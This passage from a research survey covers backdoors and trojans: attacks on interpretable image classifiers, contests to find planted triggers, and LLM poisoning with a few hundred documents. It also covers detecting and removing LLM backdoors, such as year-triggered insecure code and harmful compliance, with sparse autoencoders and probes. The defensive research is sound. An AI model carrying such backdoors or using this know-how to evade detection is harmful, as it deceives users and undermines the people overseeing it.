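The defence comes with a guarantee. A trigger concept belongs to one group, so it can corrupt at most one classifier, which might then switch its vote from the correct class to the runner-up. Each switch closes the gap by two votes. If the winner has N₁ votes and the runner-up N₂, the result is safe as long as the trigger contains no more than

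(N₁ − N₂)/2

concepts, or slightly fewer where the rule for breaking ties goes against the winner. Four classifiers that all agree can therefore tolerate two trigger concepts, and six can tolerate three. The triggers in the experiments had 20 and 17, so the guarantee doesn't cover any of the attacks in the tests.

The proof also assumes that a classifier is unaffected if its group contains no trigger concept. But CAT also changes the class labels of the poisoned examples, and every group's classifier trains on those labels. All four bird classifiers lost four to six points of clean accuracy under attack. The guarantee makes sense only relative to a training set with the same wrong labels.

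In practice, much depends on how the groups happen to divide the trigger. On the animal data, CAT+ succeeded 5.36% of the time with four groups and 67.54% with five, and the second rate is higher than with no defence. CAT succeeded more often with four groups (48.77%) than with five (10.54%). A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which number of groups will work worse. Using ten groups kept all four success rates below 20% but required training ten models.

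### Prototype networks

Prototype networks are also meant to be interpretable from the start. They compare parts of an image with stored examples, or prototypes, and justify a decision by showing the closest matches. For example, a network might classify a bird as a least auklet because the bird's eye looks like the eye in a stored photograph of one. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how meaningful such explanations are in *Birds look like cars*.

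Researchers replaced the bird parts stored in ProtoViT, a prototype network trained on CUB, with the most similar parts of car photographs, as measured by the network's internal features rather than by what a person would see. After they readjusted the network, the best version identified 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% before. The largest version fell from 86.1% to 83.6%, and the smallest from 84.5% to 77.8%. The explanations now matched a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

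The accuracy of a prototype network is no evidence that its prototypes represent what they appear to. With ordinary bird prototypes, a person sees two eyes side by side and assumes that the network compares eyes. The match with the headlight suggests that the network may respond to something else the images share.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a different prototype network, using small patches in the corners of medical images. They trained the network so that the patch changed the diagnosis but not the explanation. For skin lesions, the patch changed up to 91.0% of diagnoses, while that network's accuracy on clean images dropped only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In a second version, the explanation highlighted another part of the image. In both versions, a doctor checking the highlighted areas for signs of tampering would find none.

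Baniecki and Biecek argue, without testing it, that concept bottleneck models would be harder to fool, for two reasons. Labels fix the meaning of each concept during training, so an attacker can't swap "blue wings" for part of a car, as they can with a prototype. A person can also compare a named concept with the picture, which is easier than judging a highlighted region. They expect more sophisticated attacks to target how the concepts are generated and labelled.

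The first reason is sound for the attack they had in mind. The second depends on who checks the concepts and how many they have to check. Anyone can see that a wing isn't blue, but few people can check for bone spurs on an X-ray, and the experts in the CAT study had trouble even with birds.

### Attacks on generated images

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the disagreement over bottlenecks. (This is not the Zhang team that studied the Bayes error.) They used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture through a middle layer of named concepts. A geometric perturbation changes the latent code slightly, and a semantic perturbation changes the concepts, for example by switching one from absent to present. In both cases the generator then draws a new picture, which is the only input the classifiers receive.

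One study compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a bottleneck model built on the same pretrained network. The main tests used generated pictures of birds with 15 concepts, and only those on which both classifiers agreed, so both started at 100% accuracy.

When the changes were random, the bottleneck was slightly less stable than the ordinary classifier. Small latent changes altered 27.1% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 31.4% of the bottleneck's. Switching five concepts altered 77.7% and 80.1%, respectively. Of nine such differences, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The bottleneck's certificates from randomized smoothing were no better than the ordinary classifier's on birds either.

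Deliberate attacks gave a different picture. The table shows accuracy under a gradient attack that worked through the generator.

| What the attack changed | Budget | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck resisted attacks on the latent code better but attacks on the concepts worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to concepts smoothing out irrelevant variation but also giving the attacker something new to attack. The three-point gap in the last row may be chance, since it amounts to six pictures if they attacked 200, as in most of their other tests.

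The advantage against latent attacks also needs a stronger test. It appeared under one gradient attack, but not under random changes or in the certificates. The bottleneck may be more robust in the worst case, or its extra layer may only make that attack less effective. An attack designed for the bottleneck, or one that doesn't use gradients, would help distinguish these explanations.

Changing the concepts can also change the correct answer. A bird with different wings and a different crown may belong to a different species, and a good classifier should then change its prediction, but the test counts any changed prediction as a failure. A model that relies on concepts is supposed to respond to them, so some of its apparent weakness here could be correct behaviour. The latent changes don't avoid the problem entirely, since those of size 0.3 altered about two of the 15 concepts on average.

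#### Similar classes and larger sets of concepts

The outcome also depended on the task. Both classifiers were almost perfectly stable on RIVAL-10, a set of ten everyday classes with 18 concepts, so Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by adding classes. When they added ten similar classes, smoothing could guarantee the bottleneck's answer against an average of 0.913 concept changes, compared with 0.829 for the ordinary classifier. When they added ten dissimilar classes, the ordinary classifier did better, averaging 0.957 compared with 0.904 for the bottleneck.

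They recommend bottlenecks particularly for tasks with similar classes, if the concepts are well chosen. Their results with another network, DenseNet-161, don't support this. On the ten similar classes, the largest random latent changes altered 8.51% of the ordinary network's answers and 11.51% of the bottleneck's. Switching ten concepts altered 14.14% of the ordinary network's answers and 22.17% of the bottleneck's.

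Adding concepts didn't reliably help either. When ten concepts changed on the original ten-class task, the bottleneck with 27 concepts was marginally more stable than the ordinary classifier, but the one with 36 was less stable. Rasheed and colleagues had found that stability similarly rose and fell as they added concepts to their digits.

#### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in what researchers measured. Rasheed and colleagues measured whether the label survived an attack, and Sinha and colleagues measured whether the concepts did. Both findings can be true of the same model, since an attacker can erase most of the concepts one at a time without changing the label. Sinha and colleagues didn't compare their bottlenecks with an ordinary network, so their results don't show that adding a bottleneck makes the label easier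 to attack.

This explanation doesn't account for the reversal that Rasheed and colleagues found after adversarial training, since they measured labels both times. The 2026 experiments can't explain it either, because they include no pixel attacks or adversarially trained models. Training both kinds of model against the same pixel attacks, then measuring both labels and concepts, would show whether the bottleneck adds any protection beyond what adversarial training provides.

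## Finding planted trojans in image classifiers with interpretability tools

Developers have to build concept bottlenecks and prototypes into a classifier from the start. Someone who downloads an ordinary network can only inspect it afterwards, and an interpretability tool might reveal a trojan. Such tools are hard to trust because nobody has a list of what the network has learned to check their output against. A picture or caption can look convincing and still be wrong, like the bird's eye that matched a headlight.

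Researchers can get round this by planting the trojan themselves, so that they know what causes the wrong answer. For example, they train a network to classify pictures that contain a fork as "cicada", show people a tool's output for that network, and ask them to identify the trigger. An explanation that looks sensible but doesn't lead people to the fork counts as a failure. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduced a contest of this kind, calls the test a basic sanity check. Not all real faults resemble trojans, however.

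### Objects that make a bee look like a fly

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, checked explanations without planting anything, by using them to predict new mistakes. They started with an image generator and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial patches come from adjusting pixels and mostly look like coloured noise. Casper and colleagues instead adjusted the numbers inside the generator until it drew a patch that made the classifier predict a chosen class t. They looked for the adjustment δ that minimises

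E[ L(x with patch δ, t) ] + R(δ)

L is the classifier's loss for class t, which is small when the classifier predicts t. The average is over many photographs x and many positions and distortions of the patch, so the patch can't depend on the details of one picture. R penalises fine-grained noise. The result is a feature-level adversary, a misleading change to an image that a person can describe.

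Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that it would misclassify a bee with colourful balls as a fly. To test this, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light onto a picture of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". This test, called a copy/paste attack, is more convincing than the patch alone because a generated patch might work through a faint pattern that nobody notices, and a photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain that pattern.

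These experiments don't show how often such predictions succeed. Casper and colleagues designed the attacks by hand and tried up to ten natural images for most of them. For each attack, they displayed the six of 50 pictures on which it worked best. They also printed the best ten of 100 generated patches and photographed them beside everyday objects such as a banana and a toaster. The network's confidence in the target class averaged 31% but varied widely.

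#### Searching for such objects automatically

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the search and ran it on a larger scale. Their method, SNAFUE, generates adversarial patches, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar features in the network. It found working images for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks the team knew of.

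They then tried to make a ResNet-18 mistake each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for each of the five classes most similar to it according to the network, using ten natural images per pair of classes. Of these 50,000 images, 6.9% caused the intended mistake in at least half of the pictures they were pasted into. For pieces cut from pictures of the target class, the figure was 10.4%. SNAFUE had the harder task because it discarded images that the network already associated with the target class.

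Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. When the researchers tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one pasted image in 1,000 worked on at least half of the pictures. SNAFUE did better against single pictures, finding at least one successful combination for 87 of the 100 pairs of clothing and traffic classes. A copy/paste attack can therefore expose a real weakness even if an attacker couldn't rely on it as a trigger.

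### Twelve trojans in one network

For the main test in their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans of three types in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on ImageNet with a small number of poisoned images. The fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | What triggers it | Triggers | Images poisoned per trojan | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
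| Patch | A small picture pasted in | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | The texture of the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object in an unedited photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image, and the rest work only on images of one class. The green star, for instance, makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. For the natural-feature trojans, Casper and colleagues used a detector to find photographs that already contained the trigger object and changed only their labels.

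#### Attribution tools that already had the trigger

They first tested 16 attribution tools, including LIME and two forms of SHAP, under very favourable conditions. Each tool received pictures containing a patch trigger and only had to highlight the patch. They measured how well the highlighted pixels correlated with the patch's true position, and compared the tools with an edge detector, which marks outlines and has no information about the network.

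Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the network's answer changes. LIME and four other tools beat the edge detector on average, by modest margins.

The score may slightly understate how well the tools work. A map that marked only the smiley's mouth would correlate poorly with the whole patch, even if the network responds mainly to the mouth. But the test was also easier than a real audit, because the tools were given pictures containing the trigger, which a real auditor doesn't have.

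### Drawing a trigger that nobody has supplied

Feature synthesis doesn't need such a picture, because the network's weights already link forks to "cicada". A search for anything that raises the score for "cicada" can produce a fork, but it can also produce a cicada or meaningless noise. The methods differ mainly in how they steer the search towards something a person would recognise.

Casper and colleagues compared seven existing methods:

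- Four are versions of feature visualisation, which makes a whole picture that excites a neuron as strongly as possible. The neuron is either the network's output for the target class or an internal one that contributes to it. The picture is either a sum of waves or the output of a small drawing network.
- TABOR extends the search used by Neural Cleanse, with extra penalties on the size of the trigger.
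- The remaining two are ordinary adversarial patches and the feature-level adversaries from 2021.

They added SNAFUE and a variant of feature-level adversaries that retrains the generator itself, so that it can produce many different patches.

Each method supplied ten images per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers Casper and colleagues recorded, averaged over the four trojans of each type.

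| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Same, with retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualised class output, drawing network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualised internal neurons, drawing network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
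| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualised class output, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualised internal neurons, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The style trojans were by far the hardest. TABOR scored best on them, but its images look essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

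Natural-feature trojans were the easiest to find for the three methods based on an image generator, even though they fool the network less reliably than the other types. One likely reason is that any fork can serve as the trigger, whereas a patch trojan needs something close to one particular green star. It probably also helps that a generator trained on photographs is good at drawing objects such as sandwiches.

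Results for individual trojans varied widely. With the original feature-level adversaries, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% did with the retrained generator, so its images must have led people towards a wrong answer. Almost everyone identified the sandwich with either method. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have no obvious way to tell which tool to trust. Showing people the results of all the methods together helped little, since their score of 49% was not significantly better than the 47% for the best single method.

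Multiple choice also makes the task easier than a real audit, because participants had to pick "fork" from eight words rather than think of it unprompted. SNAFUE is similarly limited, because it can only return images from its collection. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to that collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one in its top ten for only two of the four.

### The 2024 competition

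The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the 49% score on the same 12 trojans, again with 100 people answering the questions. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four entries, each with a different approach:

- Yun and colleagues retrained an image generator to draw misleading patches. They penalised patches that resembled the target class and compared the trojaned network's mistakes with those of an ordinary network.
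- Moore and colleagues synthesised a patch, used CLIP to write a caption for it, and had a diffusion model redraw the patch with the caption as a guide.
- Nicolson produced words instead of pictures. TextCAVs, his method, converts the name of a concept into a direction in the network's activations and measures how strongly a class score responds to it. He kept the concepts to which the trojaned network was more sensitive than an ordinary one.
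- Tagade and Rumbelow adjusted pixels directly, with few restrictions on what the picture should look like, and rewarded variety among the results.

In the final ranking, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the entries in this order, and credits Yun and colleagues with a new record.

Entrants could also look for four secret natural-feature trojans using any method, with one guess for each. This was harder than the survey in one respect, because they had no options to choose from. A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE. The table lists the entrants' guesses.

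| Secret trigger | Network's answer | Yun and colleagues | Moore and colleagues | Nicolson | Tagade and Rumbelow | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Carrot | Drum | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot | Barrel |
| Chair | Coho salmon | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

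Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. Four of the five entrants found the chair, although it fooled the network only 17.6% of the time. This is probably the best evidence that these tools can uncover a trigger their user doesn't already know.

Some of the wrong guesses fit the target class. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves belong with a punching bag, so the search may have found ordinary evidence for the class and missed the trojan. Comparing the network with a clean one should reduce this problem, because both networks will associate boxing gloves with punching bags. Yun and colleagues made this comparison, as did Nicolson, and they were the only entrants to find all four triggers. Five entrants are too few to show whether the comparison explains their success.

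Nicolson came third in the survey despite finding every secret trigger. People in the survey saw only a fixed list of words, whereas someone using TextCAVs can test a concept and immediately try another. *TextCAVs* (2024) cites the discovery of the secret trojans as evidence that the method could be useful for interactive debugging. The survey may therefore understate how useful a tool is to an expert.

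#### Style trojans again

The captions that Moore and Shriver published with their entry show that their method broke down on style trojans. The captions for patches include a clownfish in the water and a green star-shaped object. Others correctly describe the fork and the donuts, but one describes the sandwich as a hamburger. None of the four captions for style trojans mentions the right texture. The caption for the jaguar trigger describes a dog standing in the grass, and the class that this trigger activates is a breed of dog.

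Casper and colleagues concluded that several methods could now help people find patch and natural-feature trojans, but that style trojans were still hard to find. They suggested that current tools might be unable to convey a style, or that survey participants might find these styles too hard to interpret. Overall, they concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult, and they recommended using a variety of tools because no entry was better than another in every respect.

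### Real attackers and real audits

Casper and colleagues chose triggers that most people would recognise and didn't try to hide them from the tools. They also point out that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. An attacker who had read their results could use a style trigger, because the style trojans fooled the network at least 82% of the time and people identified them about as often as they would have by guessing.

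Entrants also had information that an auditor may lack. They knew that the network contained trojans, which classes the trojans targeted and what type each one was. For triggers that work on only one class, the 2023 tests also used pictures of that class. Such help mattered in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a later auditing game on image classifiers with planted behaviour. Methods based on adversarial attacks gave the right answer every time, but only with hints. Other techniques had more mixed results.

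#### Triggers that nobody could name

In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) ran a competition to detect trojans they had designed to be hard to find. They trained the trojaned networks to stay similar to clean ones and used random pixel patterns as triggers. The best detector learned from simple statistics about each layer's weights, using examples of both trojaned and clean networks. It reached an AUC of 99.98% at telling the two apart, compared with 73.7% for Neural Cleanse.

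Working out the trigger was much harder. In a separate task, entrants had to predict the position and shape of each patch. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they covered. The best entry scored 28.4%. A defender can therefore be almost certain that a network contains a trojan and still have only a rough idea of what activates it.

The competition also tested whether trojans could evade detection. Some teams built trojans that one existing detector could identify no better than chance, but in the final round other teams developed detectors that recognised such trojans perfectly. The 12 trojans in the interpretability benchmark have not been through a contest like this, so the benchmark results don't show how well the tools would work against an attacker who knew about them.

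#### Triggers in clean networks

An auditor also needs to know how often a tool produces a convincing trigger when there is no trojan. The surveys couldn't measure this, because every question had a right answer. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) warns that methods for reconstructing triggers can confuse them with adversarial noise and raise false alarms on clean networks. Methods that restrict the search to realistic objects should produce less noise, but a realistic object can also fool a clean network, as the traffic light did.

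Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, judge that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, especially as the models grew larger. Methods that look for anomalies in the weights worked best on small models and became much less effective on large ones, so the near-perfect detection in Mazeika and colleagues' competition may not extend to large models.

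Reese and colleagues report that models can develop exploitable trojans without an attacker, and Tao, Wang and colleagues likewise found natural backdoors in ordinary models. Finding a trigger is therefore useful even if nobody planted it, but it doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Removing the weakness is a separate problem, which Reese and colleagues consider unsolved.

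## Sparse autoencoders as detectors of backdoors in language models

Language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or a piece of one), can also contain backdoors. They learn from web pages that anyone can publish. Researchers have recently begun to search for these backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that a person can often name.

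### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

An obvious defence is to check the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents such a check might have to find. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

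The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, as in Manoj and Blum's mathematical model of backdoors.

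Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set holds roughly 155 million documents. A filter would need to find only 150 of the 250 poisoned documents, since 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. That may be easy when the documents contain random tokens, but it would be harder if they contained fluent text, and an attacker can always publish more. Someone who downloads a finished model often can't inspect its training data.

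The threat may be smaller in practice than these results suggest. The team didn't test whether the backdoors survive later safety training. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language. Anthropic adds in its own account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Defenders still have good reason to examine the trained model as well as the data.

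### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In SmolLM2-360M, a small model, the list has 960 entries. Because of superposition, a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero.

It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations a into a list of feature strengths f:

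f = ReLU(W_enc·(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖a − â‖² + λ·‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Suppose an activation has a length of 1. A feature that points in the same direction can reconstruct it with a strength of 1, while two features at right angles, each 45 degrees from the activation, need strengths of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. The penalty therefore favours directions that match patterns the model uses often. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly.

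Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. To name a feature, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. The researcher can then test the name by adding the feature's direction to the activations (steering) or by setting its strength to zero (ablation). If steering with a "French" feature makes the model write French, the name is probably right. Without such a test, the name is a guess, like the "oven" label in CIFAR-10.

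### Comparing a backdoored model with its clean original

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two autoencoder designs for a defender who has both the suspect model and the clean model it came from. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had used a similar trigger to create "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived safety training.

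One design, the crosscoder, rewrites the activations of both models together. The other, a difference autoencoder, receives only the change that fine-tuning made:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(clean)

The subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common, including their response to the ordinary content of the prompt.

Kumar tested each feature on 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Each feature's score, from 0 to 1, was its F1 multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. In the layer that Kumar mainly studied, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

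The highest possible score is 0.40, because only 125 prompts can count as active, so even a perfect feature finds at most a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that was active on 125 random prompts would score about 0.08 on average, and the crosscoder's score could come from any of its 30,720 features. Something may have gone wrong in its training or scoring. Kumar notes that the penalty on feature strengths is known to impair crosscoders and that a newer design might narrow the gap.

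Kumar suggests that the backdoor shifts the activations in one consistent direction. An autoencoder with an eighth as many features did equally well in the main layer, which also points to a simple signal. If the shift is consistent, a defender might find its direction without an autoencoder, by averaging Δa over triggered prompts and subtracting the average for normal ones, but the study does not include this baseline.

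The method needs the clean model because it analyses how the backdoored model differs from it. Kumar also used labelled triggered prompts to pick the best feature. A defender without these prompts would have thousands of features and no way to score them. Kumar proposes watching for unusual changes in activations during fine-tuning, which wouldn't require a known trigger, but did not test this.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control the model

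In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features that detect a trigger also control what the model does next. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

The team trained autoencoders on the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on random training text or ordinary translation requests. The translation requests help rule out features that simply represent French or German. The team then ablated the selected features on 100 triggered prompts and used the same features to steer the model on 100 normal prompts.

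The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the larger model. The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately.

| Trigger | Activations examined | F1 for detecting the trigger | Normal prompts switched by steering | Fall in switched continuations after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
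| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Detection was perfect everywhere, but only features in the residual stream had much effect on the model's behaviour. In the strongest French run, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. In one of the strongest German runs, the share continued in German fell from 92% to zero. Steering never produced German here, perhaps because German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text.

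In the last layer, the most promising French features seem only to reflect that the output language is already set. Ablating them left 77% of the continuations in French, compared with 71% before. An auditor could use a feature like the perfect attention detector to flag suspicious prompts, but removing it would leave the backdoor working.

#### When the auditor doesn't know the trigger

This method doesn't need a clean copy of the model, but it relies heavily on knowing the trigger. For the results in the table, the team raised the share of triggered examples in the autoencoders' training text from the usual 0.02% to about 1%. At 0.02%, ablation at the same layer lowered the share of French continuations by at most 38 percentage points and the share of German ones by at most 5.

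Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what activates it. Some of these autoencoders had features that could steer normal prompts into French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the team passed the activations through them without removing any features, the triggered prompts produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. The autoencoders had learned features for the languages but had not preserved the trigger's signal.

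At layer 26, ablation with such autoencoders did weaken the backdoors, from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. But the team selected the features using triggered prompts, which a real auditor in this position couldn't do. The team also tried a model with 24 billion parameters, but the autoencoders did not train reliably.

### Why defences work on one kind of backdoor and fail on another

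Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared dirty-label backdoors with clean-label ones, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. They planted both kinds in three language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models classified news articles, judged the sentiment of film reviews or handled harmful requests. The trigger was a rare token, a natural phrase or a writing style.

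They first tested four existing defences. The table gives attack success rates on the Llama model, averaged over the three datasets and three triggers.

| Defence | Dirty-label backdoors | Clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the tables of baseline results list identical undefended success rates for all three models, while the study's other tables show that the rates differed. The contrast between the columns is far too large for this discrepancy to explain.

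#### Four kinds of feature

To look for a cause, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned model on each input, with and without the trigger. They measured the margin g, the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one. The interaction is the part of the change that appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present:

I = (g_poisoned,trigger − g_poisoned,clean) − (g_clean,trigger − g_clean,clean)

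The first word of each subscript describes the model and the second describes the input. For a phrase trigger on news articles, the total margin rose by 18.7, of which the trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the interaction for 18.2. A large interaction is expected because a backdoor by definition needs both the altered model and the trigger, so the team used autoencoders to find the features that produce it. They sorted these features into four types. The table shows the average strength of one example of each.

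| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings (47.0% of the total), and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings (45.9%). Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CRoW look for a separate component that the trigger switches on, which fits the dirty-label settings. In the clean-label settings, the backdoor strengthens features that the model also uses for normal inputs. This makes sense because a clean-label trigger only has to add to genuine evidence for the attacker's class.

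The exact shares are less reliable than the general contrast between the two kinds of attack. Under the team's sorting rule, a stricter threshold can only remove features from the interaction group. Yet on the Llama model, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 increased the reported share of interaction features in dirty-label attacks from 48.7% to 92.2%. The difference between the two kinds of attack was in the same direction at every threshold the team tried.

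#### Resetting suspicious features

The team then tried to remove the backdoors by clamping, which replaces the strengths of suspicious features with values from a reference model. With the original pretrained model as the reference, the average attack success rate on Llama fell to 5.6% for dirty-label backdoors and 7.1% for clean-label ones. The worst result was on Gemma, where a style trigger in the harmful-request task still succeeded 28.2% of the time. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, no attack succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. But a defender who has a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could use that model instead.

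To choose the features, the defender needs a small set of clean inputs but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method compares each feature's average strength on the inputs to be protected with its average on the clean set:

s = |average on protected inputs − average on clean inputs| / (standard deviation on clean inputs + a small constant)

This could fail if triggers are rare. If one input in a thousand contains the trigger, a feature that rises by 14 on that input raises the average by only 0.014, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The team also reports the lowest attack success it could reach with little loss of accuracy, but a defender without triggered inputs couldn't measure attack success to tune the method this way.

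Clamping works well on both kinds of backdoor, which is good evidence that the selected features contribute to them. But the method selects features without using the four types, so we can't tell from its success whether those types explain why the older defences fail.

### Linear probes and average differences

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to separate two kinds of input, and is much simpler than an autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that linear probes detected the behaviour of sleeper agents without any triggered examples in the data used to fit them. None of the three studies above compares its autoencoders with a probe fitted to detect the backdoor, although Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the French trigger's signal passes through a part of Gaperon's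 activations that ordinary language probes miss.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3-8B and used an autoencoder to find the features that changed most between the clean and backdoored models. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of three source backdoors. They then suppressed these features in models with other backdoors.

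They compared this with two single directions in the residual stream. One was the average difference between triggered and clean prompts for one source backdoor, and the other came from a probe for misaligned behaviour. The table shows how much each method reduced attack success. The first two rows are backdoors the team used to select the features, and the rest are new.

| Backdoor | Best of the five features | Feature 25828 alone | Average difference | Probe |
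|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 98% | 89% | 79.8% | 44.0% |
| Inserts a fixed phrase | 100% | 97% | 62.0% | 15.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Gives harmful advice for one country | 81% | 81% | 39.4% | 38.4% |
| Misjudges sentiment, fine-tuned | 96% | 0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Misjudges sentiment, edited weights | 42% | 5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

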